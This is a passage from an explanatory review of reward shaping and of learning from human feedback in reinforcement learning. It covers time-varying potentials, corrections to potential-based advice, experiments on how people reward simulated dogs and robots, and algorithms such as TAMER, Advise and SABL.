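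This allows even random or misleading hints. Devlin and Kudenko tested learners in a maze where the shortest route takes 41 steps. In one version, each state got a new random potential between 0 and 50 whenever the learner entered it. In another, the random potential was between 0 and the distance to the goal, which tended to reward moving away. All the learners found the 41-step route, but the shaped ones took longer. This was the first published counterexample to Laud's 2004 argument that a learner can't converge until its potentials stop changing.

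Unlike Wiewiora's starting values, time-varying potentials can add new hints during learning. An engineer could follow the owner's stages by giving the closet a high potential at first and later giving the slippers a higher one, which would keep directing the robot's exploration to the next useful place. But every bonus the robot receives is later subtracted, whereas a dog keeps its treats, so even these hints do not work quite like a trainer's schedule.

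Lewandowski and colleagues apply potential-based shaping to the teacher's reward instead of the student's. Their teacher chooses the student's next task, or adjusts some other part of its training, and loses 1 point per step until the student's performance reaches a target. The teacher is also rewarded for learning progress, which is the change in the student's performance since the last step, m(θ′) − m(θ), where θ is the student's parameters and m is its performance. Learning progress is a potential-based reward with performance as the potential, so they conclude that adding it doesn't change the best way to teach.

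Their formula has no γ, so the argument strictly holds only with a discount factor of 1. The potential must also be the same whenever training ends, which is nearly true here because training ends when performance passes the target.

The teacher earns a bonus while the student improves, and the bonus stops when the improvement does, even if the student is doing very well. Similarly, a dog owner's praise fades as the dog masters a trick. In the experiments, rewarding learning progress helped the teacher find better teaching policies than the step penalty alone did. Learning progress may be a worse guide when a teacher simply assigns whatever task the student is improving on fastest. Tong and colleagues tested four older algorithms based on that idea, and all did worse than the adaptive teacher when new actions were hard to guess.

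### Turning advice into a changing potential

People usually give advice about actions, such as "go right here", which is hard to express as a potential. Suppose an expert gives one action a potential of 1 and everything else 0. Ignoring discounting, taking that action earns a shaping reward of 0 − 1 = −1, so the expert has punished the action they meant to encourage.

Harutyunyan, Devlin and colleagues (2015), in *Expressing Arbitrary Reward Functions as Potential-Based Advice*, proposed that the learner should work out a suitable potential for itself. Call the expert's advice R†. While the learner estimates the values of its actions in the usual way, it also learns a second set of values, Φ, using −R† as the reward. Once these values are accurate, they satisfy, on average,

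Φ(s, a) = −R†(s, a) + γΦ(s′, a′)

Rearranging this gives

γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a) = R†(s, a)

The left-hand side is the shaping reward, so on average the learner receives the reward that the expert specified. Harutyunyan and colleagues also claimed that the best policy doesn't change, provided Φ starts at 0 everywhere.

They tested this on a 20-by-20 grid with the goal in the bottom right corner, where the advice gave 1 point for every move right or down. Learners that received the advice as a plain bonus got worse with practice because they found a loop of moves with a positive total reward. Learners that received it through the changing potential reached the goal sooner than learners without advice.

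The two claims can't both be true. A learner that receives exactly the expert's reward on average is in the same position as one that gets the advice as a plain bonus, which can change the best policy. In *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (2020), Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues, including Harutyunyan, found the mistake in the 2015 proof. After the other terms cancel, the one left is the potential at the time of the decision, but the proof used the potential at the start of learning. Unlike in ordinary shaping, this term differs between actions in the same state, so it can change which action looks best.

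The problem appeared even in a grid with only four cells. Reaching the goal earned 1 point, and a bad expert gave 1 point for every move away from it. Learners using the 2015 method never settled on the best route, even with much more exploration. The problem did not appear in the original experiments because they used good advice.

Behboudian and colleagues restored the guarantee by adding the current potential back whenever the learner chose an action. With this correction, learners found the best route despite the bad advice. But when the advice was good, they learned more slowly than learners with no advice. The potential becomes more negative as the learner absorbs good advice, so adding it back takes away more than the earlier shaping rewards gave.

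Their alternative leaves the reward alone. The learner estimates its action values, Q, from the task's reward only, and learns Φ separately from the advice as before. It then picks the action with the highest

Q(s, a) − ξΦ(s, a)

The weight ξ starts at 1 and falls by the same amount after every attempt until it reaches 0. Since Φ comes from the negative of the advice, subtracting it favours the actions the expert recommends. Fading out the advice this way is safer than fading out a bonus because the value estimates never contain the advice.

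The method found the best route with the bad expert and sped up learning with good advice, both on the 20-by-20 grid and in a task where a cart balances a pole. But the researchers tuned how quickly the advice faded. On the small grid, it lasted 5 attempts for the bad expert and 50 for the good one. A user who doesn't know whether the advice is good can't choose how long it should last in this way. A poor choice shouldn't change the behavior the learner finally learns, but it may waste a lot of training.

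### Which guarantees survive in modern systems

Bahrpeyma sorts methods into five classes by the strongest guarantee that still holds up. The 2015 advice method falls from the first class, whose methods exactly preserve the best policies, to the last, whose methods are supported mainly by experiments. Even the first class's guarantee is about the task and its rewards, and doesn't show that a particular neural network will learn the task.

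One complication is the replay buffer, a store of past experiences that many systems use to train on the same step more than once. The buffer might hold a step from the hall to the closet that the robot took before the potential changed. If the system keeps the hall's old potential but looks up a new one for the closet, the terms no longer cancel and Devlin and Kudenko's guarantee fails. If the system instead recalculates both terms with the current potential, the result is ordinary fixed shaping until the potential changes again, and each change gives the learner a different problem to solve.

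Modern systems also use a learned critic, a network that estimates values and trains partly on its own earlier estimates. When the shaping reward changes, the critic's prediction targets change too. The best policy may stay the same, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that the critic can track the changing targets. Bahrpeyma argues that if the potential comes from the critic, the guarantee applies only to a much larger problem whose state includes the learner's parameters, and doesn't automatically carry over to the original task.

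Many systems also normalise rewards, rescaling them to keep their size steady during training. Dividing every reward by the same number is harmless. But suppose the divisor doubles while the robot is in the closet, where the potential is 5. The robot gained 4.5 points for entering and now loses only 2.5 for leaving, or 2.25 after discounting. It still gains 2.25 points overall, even though the engineer's potential never changed.

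Nobody yet knows how fast a reward can change before a learner becomes unstable, which Bahrpeyma lists as an open problem. In Devlin and Kudenko's maze, the potential changed at every step and the learners still settled, but they stored their values in a table. Harutyunyan and colleagues' convergence argument requires the potential to be learned faster than the action values. Neither result establishes how fast a reward can safely change for a neural network with a replay buffer. Tong and colleagues' adaptive teacher doesn't need to know this speed in advance, because it returns to an easier task when the student's success rate falls. But it changes the task rather than a shaping reward, so it offers no guarantee about the policy the student finally learns.

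## How people use reward and punishment when they teach

Tong and colleagues' adaptive teacher followed an explicit rule for raising and lowering the standard, but ordinary people who teach a dog, a child or a robot rarely have such a rule. Since the mid-2000s, researchers have recorded how ordinary people use reward and punishment to teach simulated learners.

### A robot that bakes a cake

Andrea Thomaz, Guy Hoffman and Cynthia Breazeal ran an early series of these studies with a video game in which a simulated robot, Sophie, learns to bake a cake. In the set-up described in MIT Media Lab's *Sophie's Kitchen*, the robot can turn left or right, and it can pick up, put down or use things in the kitchen. The player uses a slider to send it a reward between −1 and 1.

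Eighteen people came to the lab to play a game in which they taught a robot to bake a cake. The researchers told them that they couldn't communicate with the robot directly but could occasionally let it know how it was doing. Seventeen of them succeeded, though the time this took depended heavily on how they taught.

A standard learning algorithm treats a reward as a score for what the learner has just done. The players used the slider that way some of the time, but they also used it to encourage something the robot seemed likely to do next. If the robot turns to face the flour and a player rewards it in the hope that it will pick the flour up, the algorithm credits the turn. Players also changed their strategy as they came to understand better how the robot learned, so the same reward value could mean different things early and late in a session.

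Overall, the players gave more positive rewards than negative ones. This is a problem for a learner that maximises its return, because mostly positive rewards add up to a higher return the longer a session lasts.

Thomaz and Breazeal then changed the game to fit these habits. MacQuarrie (2012) summarises the experiments from their 2008 paper, *Teachable robots*. When players could give guidance before an action as well as feedback after it, the robot needed over a third fewer actions to learn the task. In another version, the robot looked at an object before acting on it, and looked for longer when it was less certain. Players then gave more guidance when the robot was uncertain and less when it wasn't.

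A third change let players direct a reward at the robot itself instead of at the kitchen in general. Players then gave a more even balance of positive and negative rewards, which suggests that some of the earlier praise was meant to encourage the robot and had little to do with its last action. Finally, the researchers let the robot undo a bad action. It learned faster, and players felt less ignored when they punished it.

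These findings show that people use one number to send several kinds of message, but they leave open whether someone who simply rewards a good action is offering the learner something to work for or telling it that it got something right.

### Feedback as payment and feedback as a message

In *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (2019), Ho, Cushman and colleagues set out to distinguish two ways that rewards and punishments can teach. In their example, the parents of a two-year-old named Alex hug him and give him candy when he first uses the toilet. Alex could conclude that using the toilet is a good way to get candy. Or he could conclude that using the toilet must be correct, since his parents gave him candy. Ho and colleagues call the first "evaluative feedback as reinforcement" and the second "evaluative feedback as communication".

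They modelled a learner of each kind to make the difference precise. The reward-maximising learner treats the teacher's feedback as its reward and values each action by the largest return it can get after taking that action.

The action-signalling learner assumes that the teacher has a target policy in mind, written π\*, and tries to work out which policy that is. By Bayes' rule, the probability of each candidate is proportional to

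P(π\*) × P(f₀ | s₀, a₀, π\*) × P(f₁ | s₁, a₁, π\*) × …

The first term is the probability the learner assigned to that policy before any teaching. Each later term is the probability that a teacher with that policy in mind would give feedback f for action a in state s. The learner then picks the action the teacher most likely wants.

In the version that Ho and colleagues programmed, feedback of size f multiplies the odds that an action was correct by e²ᶠ. Praise counts as 0.5 and a biscuit as 1, so they multiply the odds by 2.7 and 7.4 respectively. No feedback leaves the odds unchanged. If a learner has three possible moves and initially thinks each is equally likely to be correct, praising one raises its probability from 33% to 58%, and praising it again raises it to 79%. More praise would make the learner more confident, but the learner has no reason to go back just to get more praise.

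Both learners end up doing the same thing when there is only one action to learn, such as pressing a lever once, so the researchers needed a longer task. They used a three-by-three grid in which a virtual dog starts at the bottom left and has to reach a house at the top right. The path runs up the left side and along the top, and the other four tiles are a garden the dog must avoid.

Suppose the owner gives 1 point for every correct move and −1 for every wrong one. An action-signalling dog can work out the whole route from these rewards. But a reward-maximising dog could walk in a loop, going up twice, right once, down twice through the garden and left to the start. Each time round, it loses 2 points in the garden and gains 4 on the other moves, since getting out of the garden counts as correct. With γ = 0.9, repeating the loop forever has a return of about 4.1, compared with 3.4 for going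 home.

This is a positive reward cycle, like the one that kept the simulated bicycle from its goal. The owner could remove it by rewarding the early steps less or punishing the detour more. If people create such cycles and leave them in place when a learner exploits them, they are probably not designing rewards for a learner that maximises total reward.

### Judging single moves

In Experiment 1a, 39 people recruited online helped train a "school" of 24 dogs. Each dog made one move, and together the moves covered every possible step on the grid. After each move, the participant set a slider that ran from a mild shock to a few treats, with scolding, doing nothing and praise in between. Participants were told the two sides of the scale were balanced.

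The researchers also asked whether a dog would prefer various mixtures of reward and punishment to nothing at all. Of the 39 people asked, 25 thought it would prefer two scoldings followed by two praises, and 35 thought so when there were four praises. For a shock followed by a biscuit, 16 thought the dog would prefer it, 16 thought the dog would prefer nothing, and seven saw no difference.

These answers let Ho and colleagues check each person's feedback against that person's own view of the dog, without assuming that a shock is exactly twice as bad as a scolding. By this standard, 36 of the 39 people had produced at least one positive reward cycle. The researchers also treated the slider positions as numbers and calculated the policy that would maximise each person's rewards. At γ = 0.99, that policy sent the dog in a loop for 38 of the 39. The six-step loop through the garden earned the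 dog 1.20 points on average.

Mixing physical and verbal feedback on one scale might have made the results harder to interpret, since a shock is a typical reinforcement and "Good dog!" is a typical message. Experiment 1b therefore gave 40 people a scale with only physical feedback (shock, tap, rub, biscuit) and another 40 a scale with only verbal feedback, from a harsh scolding to strong praise. Thirty-six people in the physical group and 35 in the verbal group produced cycles, and there was no detectable difference in how people used the two scales.

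Ho and colleagues grouped the participants in Experiment 1a by feedback pattern and found two large groups. Fifteen people rewarded correct moves and punished incorrect ones, much as the communication hypothesis predicts. Another 16 rewarded the dog for stepping onto any path tile, even if it was walking away from the house. The researchers call this state training, and neither hypothesis had predicted it. State training creates an even easier loop, because the dog can pace up and down the path and get a reward at every step.

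Eleven of the 16 state trainers had mentioned the house when they described the task beforehand, so most of them had understood the goal. The exact group sizes matter little. *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2015), an earlier report of the experiment, measured the similarity between people's feedback differently and found two groups of 17. Only one participant in that analysis gave feedback suited to a reward-maximising dog.

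### A dog that gets better

People who judge isolated moves by 24 unfamiliar dogs can't withdraw a reward once a dog has learned something. A trainer who uses an incremental schedule would withdraw it, so a cycle that exists on the first day might be gone by the last. Experiment 2a tested this with 37 people who each trained one dog over eight "game days". The dog's moves were preset and the same for everyone, whatever feedback it received. It improved over the first five days, performed perfectly on days 6 and 7, and walked the six-step loop through the garden on day 8.

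The participants believed they were teaching the learner, and they judged its ability accurately. Their daily ratings of its ability had an average correlation of 0.95 with the probability that it would choose correctly. Their ratings of its improvement were less accurate, with a correlation of 0.44.

The teachers also reduced their rewards slightly as the dog improved. On day 8 the loop still earned the dog 0.67 points on average, and according to the 2015 report it produced a net gain with 24 of the 37 teachers. The teachers gave larger rewards for steps closer to the house.

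Two perfect days may be too few for an owner to stop praising a dog, so Experiment 2b gave another 41 people a dog that was perfect for seven days in a row. Rewards for the early steps kept falling, by about 0.05 points a day, but were still clearly above zero on day 12, when the dog walked the loop. This time the loop earned an average of 0.19 points, which was not significantly different from zero.

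Ho and colleagues count this as support for the communication hypothesis, since people kept rewarding steps that the dog had already mastered. They also point out that other loops may still have earned the dog a net reward, and that a teacher who wanted to remove the cycle could easily have made its total reward clearly negative. Still, this result supports their hypothesis less clearly than the others do. These teachers were withdrawing rewards from a competent dog, as a trainer would, and this nearly eliminated the largest cycle as a by-product. The simple action-signalling model doesn't predict this decline, because a correct step stays correct however often the dog takes it. Feedback that shrinks as the learner improves looks more like an advantage, though the praise here fell far more slowly than an advantage would.

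### A dog that takes advantage

Neither version of Experiment 2 included a learner that exploited its teacher's rewards. In Experiment 3, people taught six kinds of program that actually learned from them. Four were reward maximisers, which differed in whether they had the grid's layout and could plan ahead, and in whether their initial reward estimates for untried moves were high. The other two were action-signalling learners. One started with equal probability on every possible policy, and the other was built on the assumption that the teacher thought of each tile as good, bad or neutral.

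Ho and colleagues first ran simulated teachers to check that the task was fair. A teacher that gave a large reward for reaching the house, and moderate punishments for entering the garden or going backwards, succeeded with all six learners. A teacher that also rewarded each correct step succeeded mainly with the action-signalling learners.

In each of the three versions of Experiment 3, 180 people trained a learner for ten game days of up to ten steps each. The learner in 3a and 3b was a dog, which moved at random a fifth of the time in 3a and never in 3b. In 3c, the learner was a four-year-old boy called Alex, who had to walk to the bathroom along a wooden floor without treading mud onto a white carpet. People could teach him only with praise and scolding.

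The results were similar each time. People taught every kind of learner to stay on the path. They usually got action-signalling learners to the house as well, but reward maximisers often turned back just short of the door to collect more praise. Among the maximisers, the ones that could plan ahead were better at maximising reward, which made them harder to teach than the ones that learned by trial and error.

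The teachers didn't adapt to this. If they had noticed that the learner was exploiting their rewards, they could have cut the rewards for the early steps. In all three versions they reduced these rewards slightly from day to day, but no faster for the maximisers than for the other learners. In 3a, the maximisers that could plan ahead even received slightly larger rewards than those that learned by trial and error.

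### Other explanations for the cycles

All these results could still be consistent with people using rewards as reinforcement, if people believe that dogs consider only immediate rewards. For such a myopic learner, rewarding each correct step is a good incentive and the cycles do no harm. Knox and Stone's 19 mountain-car trainers taught learners of this kind.

Most participants thought a dog would accept two scoldings for the sake of the praise that followed. This shows that they didn't think of the dog as wholly short-sighted, but it is weaker evidence that they thought it could plan ahead. The question offered the scoldings and praise as a package, and a dog could like the package without being able to plan a six-step lap to get it.

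Limits on session length don't justify keeping the reinforcement hypothesis either. A dog that knew it had six steps could spend two of them pacing on the path and still reach the house, and with ten it could walk the whole garden loop first. Experiment 3 provides the best answer, because its teachers could see the learner turning back for more reward. This gave anyone who had assumed the learner was short-sighted a reason to reconsider. However, they had at most 100 moves to do so, far less time than the years a dog owner has.

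Ho and colleagues did not model the effort of teaching and leave it to later work. In their games, giving a biscuit took the teacher no more effort than scolding. The slider in Experiment 1 started at "doing nothing", and a lazy teacher could have left it there. Laziness would therefore have produced fewer rewards for the early steps, and probably fewer cycles. But only about a tenth of the responses were at or near the starting point.

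Mental effort is harder to rule out as an explanation. It takes some thought to see that rewarding a step lets the learner collect more reward by undoing the step and repeating it. A teacher who wanted to reinforce the right behaviour but overlooked this would create many of the same cycles as one who was sending messages. Ho and colleagues note that people who understand reinforcement learning make this mistake too. However, the simulated teacher's incentive scheme is fairly simple, with a large reward at the house and punishments for going wrong, and people still didn't move towards it when their own approach was failing.

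State trainers may also have been teaching in stages. Ho and colleagues suggest that a teacher might want the dog to learn "stay on the path" before it learns to go to the house. The feedback from Experiment 1 and the falling rewards in Experiment 2 both fit this explanation well. But a teacher who works in stages has to move on at some point, and in Experiment 3 teachers kept rewarding learners for walking on the path in the last few days, after the learners had mastered it. Staged teaching may explain some people's early feedback, but it doesn't explain these later rewards.

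The experiments are therefore strong evidence that people don't choose rewards as incentives for a learner that maximises long-term reward. The evidence that they mean their rewards as messages is less direct, because it is mostly that learners designed to interpret rewards as messages did well. Participants also knew that the dogs and the boy were virtual, so the studies don't show how people would reward a real puppy that learned to run back and forth for biscuits. Ho and colleagues leave open whether parents create reward cycles that their children learn to exploit.

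### Why a learner might treat people differently

If people use reward and punishment to send messages, a good learner should interpret them as messages. Ho, MacGlashan and colleagues (2017), in *Social is special*, had already argued that learning from a person needs a different mechanism from learning from the rest of the world. They first consider what happens when the teacher leaves. Suppose a father praises his daughter for sharing her toys. If she shares only for the praise, she has no reason to share once he is out of the room, just as an animal stops walking down a path that no longer leads to honey. Yet children often keep doing what their parents have taught them when their parents are away.

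The paper's explanation relies on the difference between reward and value. Eating honey is a reward, while opening the jar has value because it leads to the honey. Ho and colleagues propose that the daughter takes her father's praise as information about value, whereas an ordinary reinforcement learner would treat it as another reward, like the honey. Her father knows something about what sharing leads to, perhaps lasting friendships, so she takes his praise as a sign that she is on the way to something good. If he then stops praising her, he hasn't told her anything new, so she has no reason to change her mind. She may eventually lose interest if no benefit appears.

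She may also come to enjoy sharing for its own sake, and so adopt her father's reward function as well as his estimate of value. An animal that learns only from nature would gain little from this mechanism, since it could end up enjoying things that do it no good. But a child surrounded by healthy and successful adults may do well to copy their tastes.

A learner can also infer more from a reward or punishment by treating it as a message about value than by treating it as just a pleasant or unpleasant event. Ho and colleagues imagine a toddler who climbs onto a chair to reach the kitchen counter. His mother knows that the shiny object on the counter is a butcher's knife, so she punishes him for climbing onto the chair. If the punishment is just an unpleasant event to him, he could as easily connect it with the refrigerator, which is also there every time. If he asks himself why she objected,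 he can work out that the counter and the shiny object are probably off limits too. Similarly, a learner who gets a reward for one option out of several can infer that the others are no better, but only if it knows that the teacher rewards only the best one.

The drawback is that the learner has to reason about what is in the teacher's mind. Ho and colleagues think this may be why nonhuman animals seldom teach each other with rewards and punishments, although they readily learn from both. Their evidence that humans have the necessary abilities comes mostly from research on imitation. In one study, 18-month-olds who watched an adult try and fail to do something then did what the adult had been attempting, although they had never seen it done.

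As evidence of lasting changes in taste, the paper cites a 2011 experiment by Cooke and colleagues in which children received stickers or praise for eating a vegetable they disliked. One month and three months after the rewards ended, these children were still eating more of it than children who had only been offered a taste, which is hard to explain if they were eating only for the rewards. But both stickers and praise had lasting effects, and the rewarded children may have eaten more of the vegetable during the training and grown used to it. The paper acknowledges that hardly anyone had tested these mechanisms directly on rewards and punishments.

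Some of the more direct evidence concerns how people interpret praise and blame. The 2019 paper describes experiments by Meyer and others in which people took praise as a good sign and criticism as a bad one when the teacher didn't know their ability, and the reverse when the teacher did. If praise were a fixed reward, its effect wouldn't switch from good to bad depending on what the teacher knew. In other studies the paper cites, people who punished someone for wronging them were satisfied only if the offender showed that they had understood the punishment as a message.

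Even so, rewards and punishments are not arbitrary symbols. Ho and colleagues point out that a teacher could in principle use shocks to mean "correct" and biscuits to mean "wrong", but people would find this very strange. A biscuit can mean "correct" to a dog partly because the dog likes biscuits, and in everyday teaching the same treat probably works as both a message and an incentive.

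## Algorithms that learn from a trainer's live feedback

An engineer designing a system that people will teach has to decide what a press of the "good" button means. The learner could treat the press as a score to predict, a label marking its last action as correct, or a sign that it did better than usual. The survey *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2019) names this interpretation as one of the main challenges in learning from live feedback, because it determines how the learner changes its policy.

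### Feedback as a score to predict

Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, introduced TAMER, short for "Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement". The learner gets no reward from the task itself. A person watches it on a screen and presses one key to approve and another to disapprove. At every step, the program does the following:

1. It adds up the feedback since the last step.
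2. If there was any, it works out which recent actions the person was probably responding to.
3. It compares the feedback with what its reward model predicted for those actions, and corrects the model by a fraction of the error.
4. It takes the action with the highest predicted feedback.

The second step matters most when the learner acts quickly. In the mountain car task, the car acts about every 150 milliseconds, and people need at least 200 milliseconds to react. Knox and Stone assumed a key press came between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds after the action it was meant for, with all delays in that range equally likely. If the press arrives just as a time step ends, the latest action gets no credit, the one before it gets 25%, and the two before that get 37.5% each. In Tetris, where the learner places less than one piece per second, all the credit goes to the latest placement.

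The reward model in these experiments was a weighted sum of features. For Tetris, the features described how a placement would change the board. When a trainer praised a placement, the program raised the weights of that placement's features, which also raised the predicted reward for similar placements on boards it had never seen.

TAMER is myopic: its discount factor is zero, so it chooses actions only by the immediate feedback it predicts for them. The reasoning is that an attentive trainer has already considered an action's consequences. In Tetris, for example, a trainer who sees a piece leave a hole can press the "bad" key at once, without waiting for the game to be lost ten pieces later. TAMER can therefore treat the feedback as a judgement of the action itself and learn by fitting a model to labelled examples. It usually doesn't need to explore at random, because if the trainer keeps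 punishing the action it currently rates highest, that action's predicted feedback eventually falls below another's.

Nine people trained Tetris players this way, and Knox and Stone reported each person's third attempt. In those attempts, the players cleared an average of 65.89 lines by the third game. A conventional reinforcement learner that the researchers built reached about 30 lines after hundreds of games. Programs that search directly for a good policy eventually do far better, and one averaged 586,103 lines after 3,000 games, but none of them had learned anything within the first 100 games. Most of TAMER's trainers stopped giving feedback by the end of the fifth game because they didn't think they could improve the player further.

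Comparing the programs by number of games slightly favors TAMER, because its agents learned from the judgement of people who understood Tetris, while the other programs had to learn everything from the score. But TAMER was designed to use human judgement, and the trainers didn't need any technical skill. In mountain car, the four trainers without a computer science background did at least as well as the other 15.

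### Why these learners are usually short-sighted

Engineers who write a reward function rarely set the discount factor γ below 0.9. Knox and Stone later reviewed the systems that learned from human reward and found values of 0.7, 0.75 and 0.9. Another system used 0.99, but its steps lasted only 5 milliseconds, so a reward one second away counted for about 13% of its value. Nobody had pointed out before that these systems tended to discount future reward more steeply.

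Knox and Stone thought the reason was that people praise more than they punish. In their earlier Tetris and mountain car data, 45 of 46 trainers gave more positive reward than negative in total. Even the eight Tetris trainers whose players couldn't clear ten lines in a game gave more praise than punishment. With so much praise, a far-sighted learner can probably find a loop of behavior whose total reward is positive. Knox and Stone call such a loop a positive circuit, the same thing as a positive reward cycle.

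They tested this in a grid maze with 42 people, each of whom taught a simulated robot with a discount factor of 0, 0.7, 0.9, 0.99 or 1. The shortest route to the goal took 19 moves. The robot ran an algorithm called VI-TAMER, which learns a reward model as TAMER does but then uses it to plan ahead. The algorithm recalculated the value of all 30 cells about 40 times per move, so the robot almost always did whatever maximised its return under the latest model. Failures could therefore be attributed to the objective rather than to poor planning.

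The robots' success fell steadily as γ rose. Significantly more of them reached the goal all five times with γ = 0 than with γ = 0.9 or γ = 1. When training ended, 35 of the 42 reward models contained at least one positive circuit, so a robot that maximised its undiscounted return under any of those models would never reach the goal. Even among trainers who punished more than they praised, half had created a positive circuit.

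Trainers seemed to adapt. With γ = 0 they all gave more praise than punishment, but with γ at 0.99 or 1 most gave more punishment. One trainer in the 0.9 group reported that the robot hardly responded to the reward key and that only the punishment key worked. Even with the extra punishment, most of the far-sighted robots still failed in the maze. In Ho and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, teachers barely changed their rewards when a learner exploited them.

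An engineer could remove every positive circuit by making all rewards negative. The learner would then try to reach any ending as quickly as possible, which is fine in a maze where the goal is the only ending but dangerous in one that also has a pit. Knox and Stone rejected this fix because it prevents the trainer from indicating which endings are good.

They instead changed what happens when the learner reaches the goal. In the four-cell corridor, with 1 point for a step forward, nothing for a step back and γ = 0.9, walking to the goal earns 2.71 when the episode ends there, while pacing forever earns 5.26. If reaching the goal returns the learner to the start and the rewards continue, walking earns 1 point on every step, for a return of 10, and pacing still earns 5.26.

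The same change makes it harmless for a trainer to be too generous at every step. If the trainer adds c points to every step of a task that never ends, every policy's return rises by c ÷ (1 − γ), so the ranking of policies stays the same. In a task that ends at the goal, the extra points favour whichever policy takes longest. With c = 1 and γ = 0.99, a 19-step walk to the goal gains about 17 points, while an endless loop gains 100.

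Knox and Stone repeated the maze experiment in this continuing form with 107 people. Success was now about equally common at every discount factor below 1, and highest at 0.99. They say this was the first time anyone had successfully trained a far-sighted learner with live human reward.

Far-sighted robots can also learn that the goal is a good place to be, while short-sighted ones learn only which moves their trainer liked, which doesn't help when those moves no longer work. Knox and Stone took the robots that had learned to reach the goal reliably and started them from each of ten cells off the best route. With γ = 0.99, 18 of 19 robots found the goal from all ten. When the researchers then blocked the usual route, nine of the 19 found another way, compared with one of 14 at γ = 0.9 and none at lower values. The comparison is imperfect because robots with different discount factors may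 also have seen different parts of the maze during training.

### What still failed

A program can update all 30 cells of a small maze many times per move, but it can't do this in a task with millions of states. Most reinforcement-learning algorithms concentrate their updates on states near the learner's current one. When Knox and Stone gave their robot a planner that does this, with γ still at 0.99 and the task still continuing, the median robot took 250 steps to reach the goal for the first time, compared with 70 with VI-TAMER.

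The probable cause is again the trainer's generous praise. Every value starts at zero, so a few presses of the "good" key make the cells around the robot look better than the distant ones. The robot then stays close to where it has been, and the program updates the nearby cells even more. The trainer can't correct this by praising moves near the goal, because the robot never gets there.

Giving unvisited cells higher starting values would push the robot towards them. But if those values were too high, the robot would explore for a long time against the trainer's wishes, and the trainer might conclude that it was ignoring them. Knox and Stone did not solve this problem and recommended short-sighted learning for practical use in the meantime.

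Another experiment added a pit near the start. When the task ended at the goal or the pit, the planner that updated only nearby cells did better than the one that updated every cell. The researchers suspect that the first planner did better because it was worse at finding positive circuits. A learner that is worse at optimizing its objective can serve the teacher better when that objective is wrong.

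### Feedback as a label of right or wrong

A learner can avoid positive circuits if it doesn't treat feedback as reward to accumulate. In *Policy Shaping* (2013), Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues instead treat each button press as the trainer's judgment that the action was right or wrong.

Their algorithm, Advise, assumes that each label is correct with probability C. Let Δ be the number of "right" labels for an action in some state minus the number of "wrong" ones. If the learner starts with no opinion, Bayes' rule gives the probability that the action is a good one as

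C^Δ ÷ (C^Δ + (1 − C)^Δ)

With C = 0.8, one "right" label gives an 80% probability that the action is right, two give 94% and three give 98%. One "right" and one "wrong" cancel out, leaving 50%. If C is 0.5, the trainer is guessing, and labels don't change the probability. Like Ho and colleagues' action-signalling learner, a learner that uses Advise has no incentive to seek more praise.

If only one action in the state can be best, labels on the other actions count as well. The probability that action a is the best one is then proportional to

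C^Δₐ × (1 − C)^(sum of Δ for the other actions)

Advise also lets the learner use the task's own reward, so it can keep learning when no trainer is giving feedback. A separate algorithm estimates from experience how likely each action is to be the best, and Advise multiplies these probabilities by the ones it derives from the trainer's labels. For example, a learner can go up or right, and from experience it estimates a 70% chance that up is better. Its trainer, with C = 0.8, has once labelled going right as correct. The products are 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14 for up and 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24 for right, so the learner now goes right 63% of the time. The trainer's labels never enter the learner's estimates of value, so later experience can still outweigh a mistaken label.

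Another way to combine the trainer's labels with the task's reward is to turn each label into points and add them to the reward. Alternatively, the points can serve only as a temporary bonus when the learner compares actions ("action biasing"), or the learner can sometimes take the trainer's preferred action instead of choosing its own ("control sharing"). Knox and Stone tried eight combinations and found that the last two, which directly influence the choice of action, consistently did best.

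Griffith and colleagues compared these methods with Advise on small versions of the video games Pac-Man and Frogger, using a simulated teacher. They scored each method on a scale where 0 is the unaided learner's result and 1 is the highest possible. When the teacher labelled every action correctly, Advise scored 0.77 on Pac-Man, compared with 0.58 for action biasing and 0.54 for adding the points to the reward. On Frogger it scored 0.45, and none of the others exceeded 0.16. When the labels were correct only 55% of the time, Advise did about as well on Pac-Man as a learner with no teacher, while the other three did worse than that. Action biasing did best in one comparison, on Pac-Man with a teacher who commented on half the moves and was right 80% of the time.

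Advise had one advantage in these tests, because the researchers told it the true value of C, while the other methods used settings that suited a perfect teacher. The researchers also slightly changed the games' rewards so that the simulated teacher knew exactly one best action in every state.

Learners trained to play Pac-Man scored higher with labels from people than with labels from a simulated teacher. In *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers* (2015), Cederborg, Grover and colleagues asked 26 volunteers to label the moves in videos of Pac-Man games. The researchers then trained learners on the labels, with C set to 0.7, and averaged the learners' scores over 1,000 games. On the two boards, learners with no teacher averaged 426 and 354 points. Labels from a simulated teacher raised this to 444 and 372, and labels from people raised it to 462 and 413. The simulated teacher marked all but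 one way of winning as wrong, while people accepted several good strategies. This advantage wouldn't show up in a test that allows only one correct answer per state.

### What silence means

Cederborg and colleagues' volunteers gave no feedback on 30% of the moves on average. How a learner should interpret this silence depends on the trainer's habits. Robert Loftin and others built an algorithm, SABL, that takes these habits into account. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) describe SABL as closely related to Advise, but also able to learn how often a particular trainer gives explicit praise or punishment.

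For example, suppose a trainer praises 70% of correct moves, scolds 20% of wrong ones, and otherwise says nothing. Silence then follows 30% of correct moves and 80% of wrong ones. If the learner thought a move had a 50% chance of being correct, silence should lower that to 0.3 ÷ (0.3 + 0.8), or 27%. If the trainer instead praised 20% of correct moves and scolded 70% of wrong ones, silence should raise it to 73%. Advise would leave it at 50% in both cases.

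An engineer could try to remove the ambiguity of silence by telling trainers how the learner will interpret it. Cederborg and colleagues did this in a second round, in which the volunteers unknowingly judged mirror images of the same videos. Half were told that Pac-Man would take silence to mean it had made no mistake. Learners trained on their labels averaged 447 and 371 points, clearly worse than with the original open-ended instructions. The other half were told that silence meant Pac-Man could have done better, and learners trained on their labels averaged 459 and 410, almost as good as before. The first group's labels probably worked less well because the instructions let trainers stop praising ordinary good moves, and that praise had been useful.

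### Feedback as a sign of improvement

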